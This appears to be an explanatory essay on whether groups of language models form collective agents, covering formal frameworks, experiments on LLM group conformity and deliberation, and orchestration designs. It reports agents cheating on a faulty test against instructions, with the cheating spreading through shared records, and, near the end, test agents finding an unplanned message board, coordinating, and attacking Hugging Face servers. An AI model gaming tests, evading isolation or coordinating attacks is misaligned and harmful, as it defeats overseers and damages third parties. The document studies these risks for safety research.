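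If each model instead chooses as if it moved first and the other would adapt, both pick the weekend, and a single agent becomes a valid abstraction of the pair. Whether models with a shared goal form a collective agent can thus depend on what they assume about one another. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that other forms of rationality may be especially relevant to AI agents, which may interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters.

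This example also contrasts with Kenton and colleagues' procedure. They noted that the procedure gives the wrong result when a human and a robot share a utility function, because it attributes all their decisions to one agent.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Safety researchers may also want to show that a group is not a collective agent. Proposition 16 is a first result of this kind. Roughly, it states that if none of the parts ever changes its policy, neither does the whole. It has three assumptions:

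- the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one;
- the parts that make up the supposed agent have independent mechanisms, meaning that each keeps the same policy whatever the other mechanisms are;
- the translation of the supposed agent's inputs loses no information.

Under these assumptions, the supposed agent is not a non-trivial agent. Because the abstraction is strong, some intervention in the detailed model produces each context in the simple model. The parts keep their policies under all these interventions, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. Since the translation doesn't merge any inputs, the supposed agent also responds to the same inputs in the same way in every context.

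The third assumption prevents the simple model from showing a policy change that didn't happen. Suppose some software always retries an installation after a network fault and never after a disk fault, but the simple model records both as "failure". If network faults become more common, the software will retry after a larger share of failures. Its policy will seem to have changed in the simple model, although its rule is the same.

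Proposition 16 applies to some versions of the panel that votes on each next step until the patch is in place. Suppose each of its models follows a fixed rule, such as answering "yes" if the log mentions a timeout. The panel still tries the second server when the first one fails, but only as a fixed response to an input. It would go on using the second server even if someone altered it so that installing the patch there wiped the server's data, so the panel is not a non-trivial agent.

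The result is less clear if the models are language models that read about the alteration and vote differently. One could call this a change of policy, which makes the panel a possible agent. One could also treat the notice they read as another input to an unchanged policy, in which case Proposition 16 could rule agency out. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises this objection to the procedure of Kenton and colleagues. They leave open what makes a variable a mechanism, so one can draw essentially the same system with or without mechanism variables and get different answers about whether it contains an agent. The objection also applies to the 2026 framework, because it starts from a model in which someone has already decided what the mechanisms are.

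A related choice is how much of a system's history to include. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat won't adapt if someone converts the heater into a cooler, so by itself it isn't an agent under their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, a panel with fixed rules could be part of an agent that includes the engineer who rewrites them.

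### Five countries that vote on pollution

To measure degrees of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d are positive numbers that differ between citizens. Each citizen thus benefits from their own country's pollution, but less and less as it grows, and suffers from the total. The interventions reduce a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

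In the simple model, each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form, A × q − B × q² − D × Q². Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the country's best response:

q = A / 2B − (D / B) × Q

Only the ratios A/B and D/B matter, and the researchers assumed that a tax affects only A/B. They estimated D/B for each country by taxing the other four and observing how the country's own pollution changed with the total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of taxes to estimate A/B for every country. They tested the model on 500 new sets of taxes and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the untaxed level of pollution.

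| Voting mechanism | Average error of the baseline | Average error of the agent model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The errors are totals for the five countries. For scale, with no taxes and every parameter at its average value, the countries would together emit about 8.3 units.

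Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level of pollution with the highest total utility. Payments ensure that citizens do best by reporting honestly. Such a country is a collective agent by construction, because a sum of utility functions of this form has the same form. The 5 percent of the baseline's error that remains therefore comes from estimating the model, not from countries failing to behave like agents.

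Under median voting, each citizen votes for their preferred level of pollution and the median wins. The median voter can change when taxes change or when other countries pollute more, and the new median voter may care more about total pollution. So there may be no utility function of the assumed form that fits such a country exactly, but the model still predicted its pollution well.

The third mechanism picks one citizen of each country at random and follows that citizen's preferences. On any single occasion, the country behaves exactly like a rational agent, because it does what the chosen citizen, its dictator, would choose. It also satisfies any requirement of consistency, as a panel does if one model decides. But the next dictator may want something quite different. If citizens ignored the total, the highest level that any of them could prefer would be more than three times the lowest.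 Because the country's goal changes from one draw to the next, its response to a tax can't be predicted from any fixed goal.

A group can therefore make consistent judgments without being a collective agent. Consistency concerns the judgments made on one occasion, but the causal test requires the same goal to explain what the group does across many situations. Suppose a different model, chosen at random, decides for the patch panel each night. Every decision would have a coherent set of reasons, but a week of decisions would be of little help in predicting the next one.

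Under the random dictator, large errors were inevitable for the simple model because it gave one prediction for an outcome that depended on a random draw. The baseline did almost as badly. A model that drew the country's goal at random could match the spread of outcomes better, but it would describe a different agent with each draw.

The success with median voting is also weaker evidence than it seems. Any five levels of pollution are an equilibrium if each country's A/B equals 2 × (q + (D/B) × Q). The network's A/B could take any value based on all 1,000 taxes, so a good fit shows mainly that taxes affect pollution in a regular way. A network that predicted pollution directly, without assuming any agents, would have been a more informative baseline than one that ignored the taxes. A harder test would be to force one country to pollute more and check whether the model predicts how the others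 react.

### A thinner notion of agency

The simulated citizens follow formulas, and the researchers ran no experiments with language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published about a year earlier, noted that there were no known examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and named causal games as a natural tool for studying emergent goals. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest uses such as checking whether two models in a debate are colluding against the judge. Proposition 16 would be of limited help there because it requires that the debaters never adapt, which would prevent them from being useful.

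The framework describes only systems that have settled into an equilibrium. Models that learn at the same time can instead keep cycling, each adjusting to the other's last change. An engineer would also have to decide how much error to tolerate, since a real group will rarely match a simple model exactly.

Even if the causal test worked perfectly, passing it wouldn't establish group agency in List and Pettit's sense. They require a group agent to represent its situation and its goals, whereas the test considers only the group's behaviour. In a textbook model of a competitive market for one good, for example, buyers and sellers trade the quantity that a single agent would choose to maximise their total gains. If costs rise, the quantity falls just as that agent would reduce it. Such a market could pass the test as an agent that maximises total gains, although none of the traders has that goal.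 Under List and Pettit's theory it isn't an agent, because nothing in it represents the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more to agency than goal-driven rational behaviour.

The thinner notion may sometimes be enough for safety. If a group of models reliably counteracts every attempt to change some outcome, engineers have a problem whether or not anything in the system represents that outcome as a goal. But a designer who wants to remove the goal has to know where it comes from, and the behavioural test doesn't reveal that.

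### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit had earlier called for a mathematical theory of such cases. Kulveit uses the term "hierarchical agency" for systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, such as a company and its departments or a state and its citizens. Kulveit calls the whole a superagent and the parts subagents, and uses Dennett's criterion to decide what counts as either.

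Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict and cooperation before game theory, when people had many scattered insights from war, gambling and board games but no common mathematics. A good theory would have to describe wholes and parts with the same type of object, so that a superagent can itself be a subagent of something larger. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. A good theory would also have to be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels, and its objects should have something like goals and beliefs.

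The causal framework meets the first requirement, because the collective agent in a simple model is the same kind of object as the members in the detailed one. It only partly meets the third. An agent that plays best responses has a goal, but the framework doesn't represent beliefs that differ from the facts, so a group that acted sensibly on a false belief would look irrational.

The framework is worst at describing conflicts between a group and its members. Kulveit wants to describe a company that tries to make its employees more loyal, or a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense. In a mechanised abstraction, the collective agent replaces the members whose decisions it combines. The simple model has no separate variables for those decisions, so it can't show the group acting on its own members or a member resisting the group.

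A reviewer of Kulveit's article sketched a small model that avoids the problem of constant utilities. In this model, one can ascribe intent to a choice only if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option, which a constant utility never does. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss coins, each may have a reason, such as a belief that the other would anticipate and exploit a definite choice. But the pair has no collective intent, because someone who controlled both could always do at least as well by picking a definite pair of sides. If both choose definite sides, the pair can have collective intent.

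Other readers were more sceptical. One thought that treating a human mind as a collection of agents is not very useful, and expected the same of early general AI systems, whose components would not be much like agents. Another suggested that agency comes in degrees, and that companies, countries and mobs are somewhat less agentic than people.

Kulveit's most ambitious hope is a theory that can express ideas such as a superagent being kind to its subagents. Some people handle conflicting motives by suppressing one, while others look for an arrangement that satisfies all of them. The causal test can't distinguish these approaches, because a country that maximises its citizens' total utility and a country under a permanent dictator could both pass it perfectly.

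## Experiments with groups of language models

Researchers have begun to compare groups of language models with the same models asked alone, and the groups often answer differently. This can happen because discussion changes the members' minds, so that they end up holding the group's view themselves, or because interaction strengthens a preference they already had. List and Pettit's theory concerns a group that holds a judgment its members still reject, like the panel that installs a patch against the advice of all its models. To detect such a judgment, an experimenter has to ask the members again after the group has decided.

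### Discussions that change minds

Groups of people are more willing than individuals to accept harming one person to help many. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. Six models first rated moral dilemmas alone, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus.

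Models rated direct personal harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, as more acceptable in groups than alone. Across all models, the odds of a higher rating on such dilemmas were about 1.8 times as great in a group. Ratings didn't change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. The table shows the effect for each model and the results of a questionnaire that measures willingness to do direct harm separately from equal concern for everyone.

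| Model | Odds of a higher rating in a group, relative to alone | Willingness to do direct harm | Equal concern for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 | Higher | No significant change |
| Qwen3 | 3.4 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.2 | Higher | Lower |
| QwQ | 2.0 | Higher | Lower |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 | Higher | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 (significant only in groups of three) | Higher | Lower |

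It is less clear why the shift occurs. Keshmirian and colleagues pooled the models' results and report that groups showed more equal concern for everyone, but their figures show no significant rise in this concern for any single model and a fall for three.

After each discussion, the agents also gave a private rating. In the one discussion the paper prints in full, a parent must either hand over one of two children to a doctor who will kill the child, or lose both. The two agents began with ratings of 2 and 3 and ended at 6. In private, one stayed at 6 and the other rose to 7, so these agents had changed their minds and were not just going along with the group. The paper doesn't tabulate private ratings separately, so it's unclear how typical this was. It also lacks a control in which a single copy reconsiders its answer for six rounds, so some of the shift may come from longer reflection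 rather than from having a partner.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides better evidence about members' views after discussion. The study used three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered alone, exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed, and then answered again in private. The tasks were to estimate the number of disks in a jar, rate 100 papers submitted to a conference, look for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup (without the final private stage). On all four tasks, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the three models' initial answers. The groups' World Cup forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on a betting market, although the models had no information about the preceding year of football.

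In the cases involving sabotage, 417 of the 447 private answers matched the rating the group had just agreed on. At most 7 percent of the answers therefore came from members who rejected the group's rating, and some of those members may have changed it by only a point. In the jar task, the private estimates were on average slightly more accurate than the agreed ones, so some members must no longer have held the estimate they had just accepted as a group. But this is a small numerical difference, much like an average that matches nobody's estimate, and it doesn't involve the connected judgments that List and Pettit's argument is about.

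Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups of three copies of one model on the jar and paper tasks. After discussion, these groups were no more accurate than the average of the copies' initial answers. Together with the results on moral dilemmas, this suggests that copies can change one another's answers through discussion without gaining any information.

### Groups that settle on what their members disfavour

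A group that chooses the opposite of what its members prefer seems closer to what List and Pettit describe. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two agents, drawn at random from a population, each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The researchers measured how likely four models were to choose each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of many sizes.

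In tests of 11 pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened a model's preference, created one where it had none, or reversed one. Llama 3.1, for example, prefers "straight" to "gay" when it has no memories of the game, but simulated populations of six or more favoured "gay". Larger populations also had more predictable outcomes. GPT-4o has almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its populations settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and practically always with 1,000.

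In a small population, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. In a large one, chance evens out, and the result depends on how the model responds to what it remembers. If the model switches more readily to "gay" than to "straight" after encountering the word, repeated encounters can reverse its initial preference. A simple majority vote among independent voters can't produce this reversal, because it only strengthens the preference they share, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

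By the end of such a game, though, each member accepts the group's word and uses it because it predicts that its next partner will too, just as people who would rather drive on the left still drive on the right in France. Only a new copy with no memory of the game would choose differently. Flint and colleagues add that this kind of bias is internal to the game and differs from a conflict with human values.

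De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a similar effect with opinions. In their main simulations, 50 copies of a model each held one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked for its own. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the answers well in almost all cases:

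P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

P is the probability that the agent chooses opinion A, and m is the share of agents who hold A minus the share who hold B. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for A. (The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.)

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the others hold B, it chooses A only 8 percent of the time. A large group that starts with more than about 72 percent for B therefore settles at around 94 percent for B, although every member leans towards A. If h were above about 0.27, the group would end up with a majority for A from any starting point.

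According to this theory, groups of Google's Gemma 3 agents could get stuck on the opinion their members disfavour for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, and groups of ChatGPT agents for about 30 percent. Simulations that started with a large majority for the disfavoured opinion agreed well with these predictions. Outsiders can also push a group into such a state. In one run, the researchers took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and then removed those 35. The group kept the opinion the outsiders had imposed. De Marzo and colleagues call this a collective memory, because the group's position reflects a past event that no agent remembers.

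This result comes closest to showing a group attitude that the members would reject alone, but each agent still endorses the majority's opinion when asked. It resembles List's example of a regime that everyone supports because everyone else seems to. The group's opinion is also an aggregate attitude, since it is only a count of the members' current opinions. The researchers inferred each model's preference from its answers in groups, and these may differ from the answers it would give if it had never heard of the others.

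### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another without deciding anything together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, many of which could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The figures below come from several of these experiments.

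| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| Cheats that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test instead.

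Vaid also connected agents in 12 networks of 256 agents each, where each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of agents without one. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheats after three rounds was 12 percent.

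Each cheating agent in such a network wrote its own cheat, and there was no collective decision for its members to reject, although an observer could get the impression that the network had a goal of its own, to pass the tests by any means. In some of Vaid's teams, cheating was already common in the first round, before the record contained anything, because their instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The effect of this sentence doesn't need a group to explain it, since 30 of 68 agents cheated when they received it while working alone, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

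The habit also stayed mostly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record was empty. If a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. So the behaviour changed in particular runs of the model. This matters when asking whether the "members" agree with the group, because a run that has read the record and a new copy can give different answers.

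### Do models converge more than people?

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts about an ethical dispute or a news story, assigned each a "yes" or "no" position, and let them discuss the issue for three rounds. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous. Entropy fell with each round and ended well below its level in online discussions among people.

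The groups moved partly towards the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. The final majority matched that answer in 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model and on who could read whose messages. Coin tosses would match about half the time, so the lower figures are weak evidence of a pull towards the model's direct answer, and the higher ones are stronger evidence. To that extent, the study shows a bias that the members shared from the start and that returned during discussion.

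The agents reached agreement, but by the end 22 to 72 percent of the facts that mattered to the issue had disappeared from all their messages. For GPT-4.1 and news stories, 68 percent disappeared when the agents held a discussion, but only 19 percent when each agent revised its own text without reading the others'. In a separate test, groups reached the wrong verdict 19 percent of the time on clear-cut moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had the full description. These groups reached judgments that the model rejects when asked alone, but a majority of their members held the wrong view by the end, probably because the facts against it had dropped out of the discussion.

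*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Groups of models had about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human citizens' assemblies. Discussion moved the models' views further apart, whereas it brought people's views closer together. The two results may be compatible, because Wan and colleagues assigned their agents opposing positions. Those agents started with more disagreement than the model would have produced by itself and could hardly move further apart, while a group that starts out nearly uniform has more room to diverge. Both findings suggest that models without assigned positions disagree less than people do, but it remains uncertain whether discussion reduces their disagreement further.

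Giving one model the final say doesn't protect it from the others' influence. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a model answer factual and reasoning questions after reading the opinions of five peers, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models remained fairly accurate with one or two such peers, but their accuracy dropped sharply with three. With five, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10 percent. Here too a member of the group changed its answer, as the deciding model adopted its peers' mistake. These were fairly small or older models, and stronger ones may resist better.

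### What agreement does to the dilemma

Majority verdicts can be inconsistent only if the models disagree, and models disagree less when their answers are correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between runs of one model to differences in difficulty between questions, since all the runs tend to do badly on the hard ones. As a panel of such runs grows, its verdict on each question becomes more likely to match the answer the model gives most often, and its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right.

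To calculate the effect on the patch case, suppose each of three models accepts each premise with a probability of 75 percent. For each premise, the three models share one answer with probability ρ and otherwise answer independently. The correlation between any two models' answers is then ρ.

| Correlation between the models' answers | Chance of an inconsistent majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
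| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 1% |
| 1 | 0% |

Let a be the probability that all three models accept a given premise, and b the probability that one particular model is alone in rejecting it. The chance of a contradiction is 18ab² + 24b³. Each term contains at least two factors of b because at least two models have to be outvoted on different premises. If all the rejections come from one cautious model, the other two accept every premise and favour installing, so there is no contradiction. Contradictions are therefore more likely in panels of models with different blind spots than in panels with one habitual dissenter.

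Conformity can remove the dilemma but lead to opposite decisions, depending on which votes an engineer shows the models. Suppose each model in the patch case sees how the other two voted on each premise and adopts the majority view. All three then accept every premise and conclude that the company should install the patch, which they had unanimously opposed. If they see only one another's conclusions, they already agree, so they continue to oppose the patch.

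In both cases, the group's view is now also the view of each member. Convergence therefore makes contradictions rarer and the group's judgments easier to reduce to its members'. Unidimensional alignment is enough for consistency, even without full agreement, but the median member's judgments then still match the group's on every question. A panel of diverse models that vote on the premises without discussing them is most likely to produce a judgment that no member holds, and also most likely to produce inconsistent majorities.

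### How to test for the dilemma directly

No published experiment appears to have counted how often the majority answers of a group of language models to connected questions are inconsistent, though a direct test would be fairly simple. Recent work on aggregating judgments, such as Nagai and Ono's, is formal, and in the experiments above, the models gave a single rating, choice or piece of code at a time.

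An experimenter could collect files on 1,000 software flaws and ask the four questions of the patch case about each, stating the company's rule for when to install. The experimenter could also test a set of questions with tighter logical connections, such as pairwise comparisons of three installation times. The choice of cases would strongly affect how often contradictions appear. Three independent copies that each accept every premise 95 percent of the time would contradict themselves as a group in only about 3 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent in the table above. Ambiguous files would make contradictions easier to study, but only a random sample of real flaws would show how common they are in practice.

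Some panels should have three models from different developers, some should have three copies of one model that all see the same file, and some should have three copies that each see a different part of it. Each model would answer all four questions in one conversation, before any discussion. The main count would exclude panels in which any member broke the stated rule, because the dilemma concerns voters who are each consistent. The experimenter should still report how many panels this excluded, since an engineer would have to deal with them too.

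The experimenter could then apply several procedures to the same answers, taking a majority vote on every proposition, only on the premises, or only on the conclusion. The main result would be the share of panels whose majority votes contradict one another. If the true rate were 1 percent, 1,000 panels would produce about ten contradictions, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of two. If none occurred, the rate would very probably be below 0.3 percent. Comparing the observed rate with the rate expected if the models answered independently would show how much the correlation between their answers reduces contradictions. Repeating the votes after a discussion would measure the effect of conformity.

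A further stage would test for the kind of group attitude that List and Pettit describe. It could follow the sequence that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used, in which members answer alone, then as a group, then alone again. If the vote on the premises produced a decision that most members had opposed, the software would show each member the result and the votes behind it, and each would answer in private whether the decision should stand. A new copy that had seen only the file would answer the same question, to show how much the members' views had moved. If the members now accepted the decision, the procedure would have changed their minds, as discussion did in the earlier experiments. If they still opposed it and the software installed the patch anyway, the system would be acting on a judgment that its members reject.

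## Which orchestration designs could give a system its own goal

Five features of an orchestration design bear on whether the whole system could have a goal that none of its components has:

1. The rule that combines the models' outputs looks across propositions, as when votes on three premises settle a conclusion.
2. The system keeps its past conclusions, and they bind later ones.
3. It detects clashes between its conclusions and repairs them.
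4. Its conclusions control what it does.
5. The pattern survives when someone replaces a member.

List and Pettit's impossibility theorems show why a rule that covers several propositions together is needed. Control over action is the last of List's three conditions for agency.

Pettit (2003) makes the case for memory and repair in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. A group that pursues a purpose has to judge which opportunities it has and which means would work, so it builds up a history of judgments. Sooner or later, these judgments allow only one consistent answer to a new question, but the members may vote for another. If the group follows the vote, it will act on conflicting judgments, and its actions can't all serve the same purpose. It will also lose the respect of members and outsiders. The group can restore consistency by cancelling an old commitment, but nobody would take it seriously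 if it did so every time. Pettit concludes that such groups are under great pressure to let past judgments settle new questions.

Only part of this argument carries over to software. A panel that keeps reversing its decision about a patch wastes effort whether its members are people or models. But models don't leave a panel that is ridiculed for inconsistency, so the pressure to be consistent has to come from the people who use the system. They might add a record of past decisions or switch the panel off.

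The requirement that the pattern survive the replacement of a member is inferred from the meaning of "irreducible" and does not appear in any of these sources. If a goal vanishes when an engineer swaps one model for another with different views, it probably belonged to the model that was removed. This test can be wrong in both directions. A group's own goal may be lost when one member leaves, as when a band breaks up after its singer quits. One member's goal may also outlast that member, as when a new manager takes over the old one's aims by reading the job description.

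Treating the five features as a single checklist is also an inference. Memory, repair and control over action would help any agent keep a goal, including a single model with a notebook. The other two features help show whether the goal belongs to the group or to one of its members.

### The patch case over a week

Suppose the company asks its panel one question a day. Model 1 still denies that the patch works, model 2 that the flaw is serious and model 3 that the downtime is bearable. All three accept the company's policy on when to install a patch. They also accept that the company should hold back other software releases if and only if it should install the patch.

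| Day | Question | Models that say yes | Panel without a record | Panel with a binding record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Is the flaw serious? | 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Tuesday | Does the patch work? | 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Wednesday | Is the downtime bearable? | 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Thursday | Install the patch? | None | No | Yes |
| Friday | Hold back other releases? | None | No | Yes |

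Without a record, the panel holds five separate polls. Its answers are inconsistent by Thursday, but the company does not install, in line with every model's vote. With the record, Thursday's votes make no difference, because the first three answers already imply that the company should install. Friday's answer follows from Thursday's. By the weekend the software has scheduled an installation and stopped all other releases, although all three models would vote to cancel both.

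As in any sequence of votes, the order matters. If the company had asked on Monday whether to install, the refusal would have gone on record first, and later answers would have had to be consistent with it.

Pettit describes how an intention arises in a group of workers with the same pattern of votes. Once they have voted on the premises, the chair can announce that the group's intention is fixed, although no member yet intends the group to act that way. The members form matching intentions afterwards, because the group can only act through them. The group's intention therefore causes the members' intentions and is not made up of them. Likewise, if the software calls a model on Saturday to prepare the server, that model's intention would be an effect of the system's intention.

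Now suppose the company replaces all three models on Sunday, and each new model would answer that the patch doesn't work. If the panel never reopens a settled question, it keeps its plan through a complete change of membership, but only because it ignores three new pieces of evidence. Pettit expects an agent to give up a belief when the evidence turns against it, so never reopening questions makes the panel consistent but not rational. A better design would ask the new models Tuesday's question and cancel the installation.

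The more judgments a plan rests on, the more likely it is that no model's answers support it. Suppose a plan requires a yes to every question, and each of three models independently answers yes to each question 75 percent of the time.

| Number of questions | Chance that the record commits the panel to the plan | Chance that no model favours the plan, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 3% |
| 5 | 43% | 16% |
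| 10 | 18% | 57% |
| 20 | 3% | 92% |

Each further question is another chance for each model to be outvoted. Long plans of this kind rarely pass, but when one does, usually no model still supports it. If the models tend to give the same answers, it would take more questions for a plan to lose every model's support.

In the patch case, the panel only commits itself to new means, since the company wrote the policy that the installation serves. A record can also give a panel a priority that no model has. Suppose the three models rank four of the company's concerns:

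| | Ranking, most important first |
|---|---|
| Model 1 | Uptime, new features, saving money, security |
| Model 2 | New features, saving money, security, uptime |
| Model 3 | Saving money, security, uptime, new features |

On Monday the panel ranks security above uptime, on Tuesday uptime above new features, and on Wednesday new features above saving money, each time by two votes to one. To stay consistent with those votes, it must rank security above saving money, although all three models rank saving money above security. This is a longer version of Condorcet's cycle. If the software set budgets from the panel's past rankings, the company would spend money on security that every model would rather save. Nobody wrote that priority into the system, though whoever chose the order of the questions influenced it.

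### A verdict on each design

The table applies the five features to the usual form of each design. An engineer could change many entries by adding a record or a check to the design.

| Design | Looks across propositions | Past conclusions bind | Repairs clashes | Controls action | Survives replacement | Where a goal would belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | No | No | No | Sometimes | No | The chosen model |
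| Planner with workers | In the planner | In the planner's notes | In the planner | Yes | Of workers only | The planner |
| Debate with a judge | In the judge | No | In the judge | Sometimes | Of debaters only | The judge |
| One-off vote | No | No | No | Sometimes | Partly | Nothing |
| Premise-based approval gate | Yes | No | Within one decision | Yes | Yes | The designer |
| Generator with critic | In the critic | Within one task | Yes | Yes | Often | Usually the components, sometimes the whole |
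| Market of agents | No | Only contracts | Only through trade | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Shared lasting record | If the rules require it | If the rules require it | If the software checks | If the software acts on it | Yes | The whole, if all the conditions hold |

A router has no goal beyond those of the models it calls. If it always picks the cheapest model, that is because its designer wanted to save money, and the router itself doesn't represent that goal.

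Planners and judges compare propositions and resolve conflicts between them, but they do this inside one model. Suppose one worker reports that the patch works and another reports that the test server was faulty. The planner detects the conflict and orders a new test because it has the goal of the work. A replacement planner with the same instructions would probably carry on, but it would have the goal too, so the continuity still depends on a component that holds the goal. In a debate, each debater may have the goal of winning, but the judge's standards determine what the system concludes. If an engineer swaps in a stricter judge, the same arguments can lead to a different verdict.

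A panel that votes once and disbands has no goal of its own. Its verdict may trigger an action, but nothing in the system works to uphold the verdict afterward, and a second panel may reverse it. Any aim the voters turn out to share is one they had before the vote.

A premise-based approval gate is a harder case. It can reach a judgment that no model holds, and it acts on that judgment by allowing an installation. But it treats every patch as a new case and does nothing if the installer fails. The designer's policy sets the aim it serves, which is to install the patches that meet certain conditions. Pettit mentions a view on which something that behaves like an agent isn't one if its behaviour results from remote control or advance rigging. He sets this worry aside for groups of people because they form their judgments internally. The worry is more serious for a gate, because the models supply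 the judgments but the designer has fixed in advance what follows from every combination of them.

The proof about actor-critic systems shows that a pair such as a generator and a critic can pursue a goal that neither part pursues. Most pairs of language models can be explained without this, because the engineer tells both models what the product is for. The goal would belong to the pair only if the generator's sole aim were to pass the critic's review and the critic's sole aim were to grade accurately. Even then, the designer would supply the criteria, and the pair would stop pursuing the goal once the critic accepted the work.

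In a market, each agent has its own goal and prices coordinate them, but no one has to keep tomorrow's prices consistent with today's. Nothing in the market represents a common goal either, even if the market behaves as though it had one. An exchange that stored a target and adjusted its fees until trade met it would represent a goal, though that goal would usually belong to whoever set the target.

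Whether a shared record could give a system its own goal depends on how the system uses the record. If agents can read old notes and ignore them, the record only stores information. In the week-long patch case, the software derives new conclusions from old ones and acts on them, even if the current models' outputs disagree. That design has all five features if it can also reopen questions when new evidence arrives. It still needs a way to respond when a step fails, and if it gives that job to one model and tells it the aim, a single model holds the goal again.

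### A message board that bound its users

In 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in which it intended each agent to work alone, but the agents found an internal service that they could use as a message board. This gave them a shared record that nobody had planned, and it began to influence them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Grinbaum (2026) interprets the case in *The Hermon Moment*, using a study by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

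The agents developed markers such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, rules about who owned a resource, and coordinator roles. When a coordinator disappeared, others took over its files and projects. Some agents risked ending their own runs to gain information for the rest. One agreed to do so, writing "We should obey collective", and then asked for a delay. Another agent reminded it to "please honor commit", and the first agent's reasoning ended with "We'll honor".

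Grinbaum calls the social order that the agents created "the Board", as distinct from the message board they used. Agents produce conventions and commitments through many small exchanges, and then they and later agents encounter these as if they came from outside. Grinbaum calls this process self-transcendence. On this interpretation, the Board is more than a statistical aggregate but less than a corporate agent.

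The five features lead to a similar verdict. Commitments outlasted the agents that made them and influenced what others did, although some agents disobeyed. But the Board had no unified procedure for reaching decisions, so nothing ensured that its demands were consistent. The VETO and HOLD markers kept agents from interfering with one another's work but did not reconcile their judgments.

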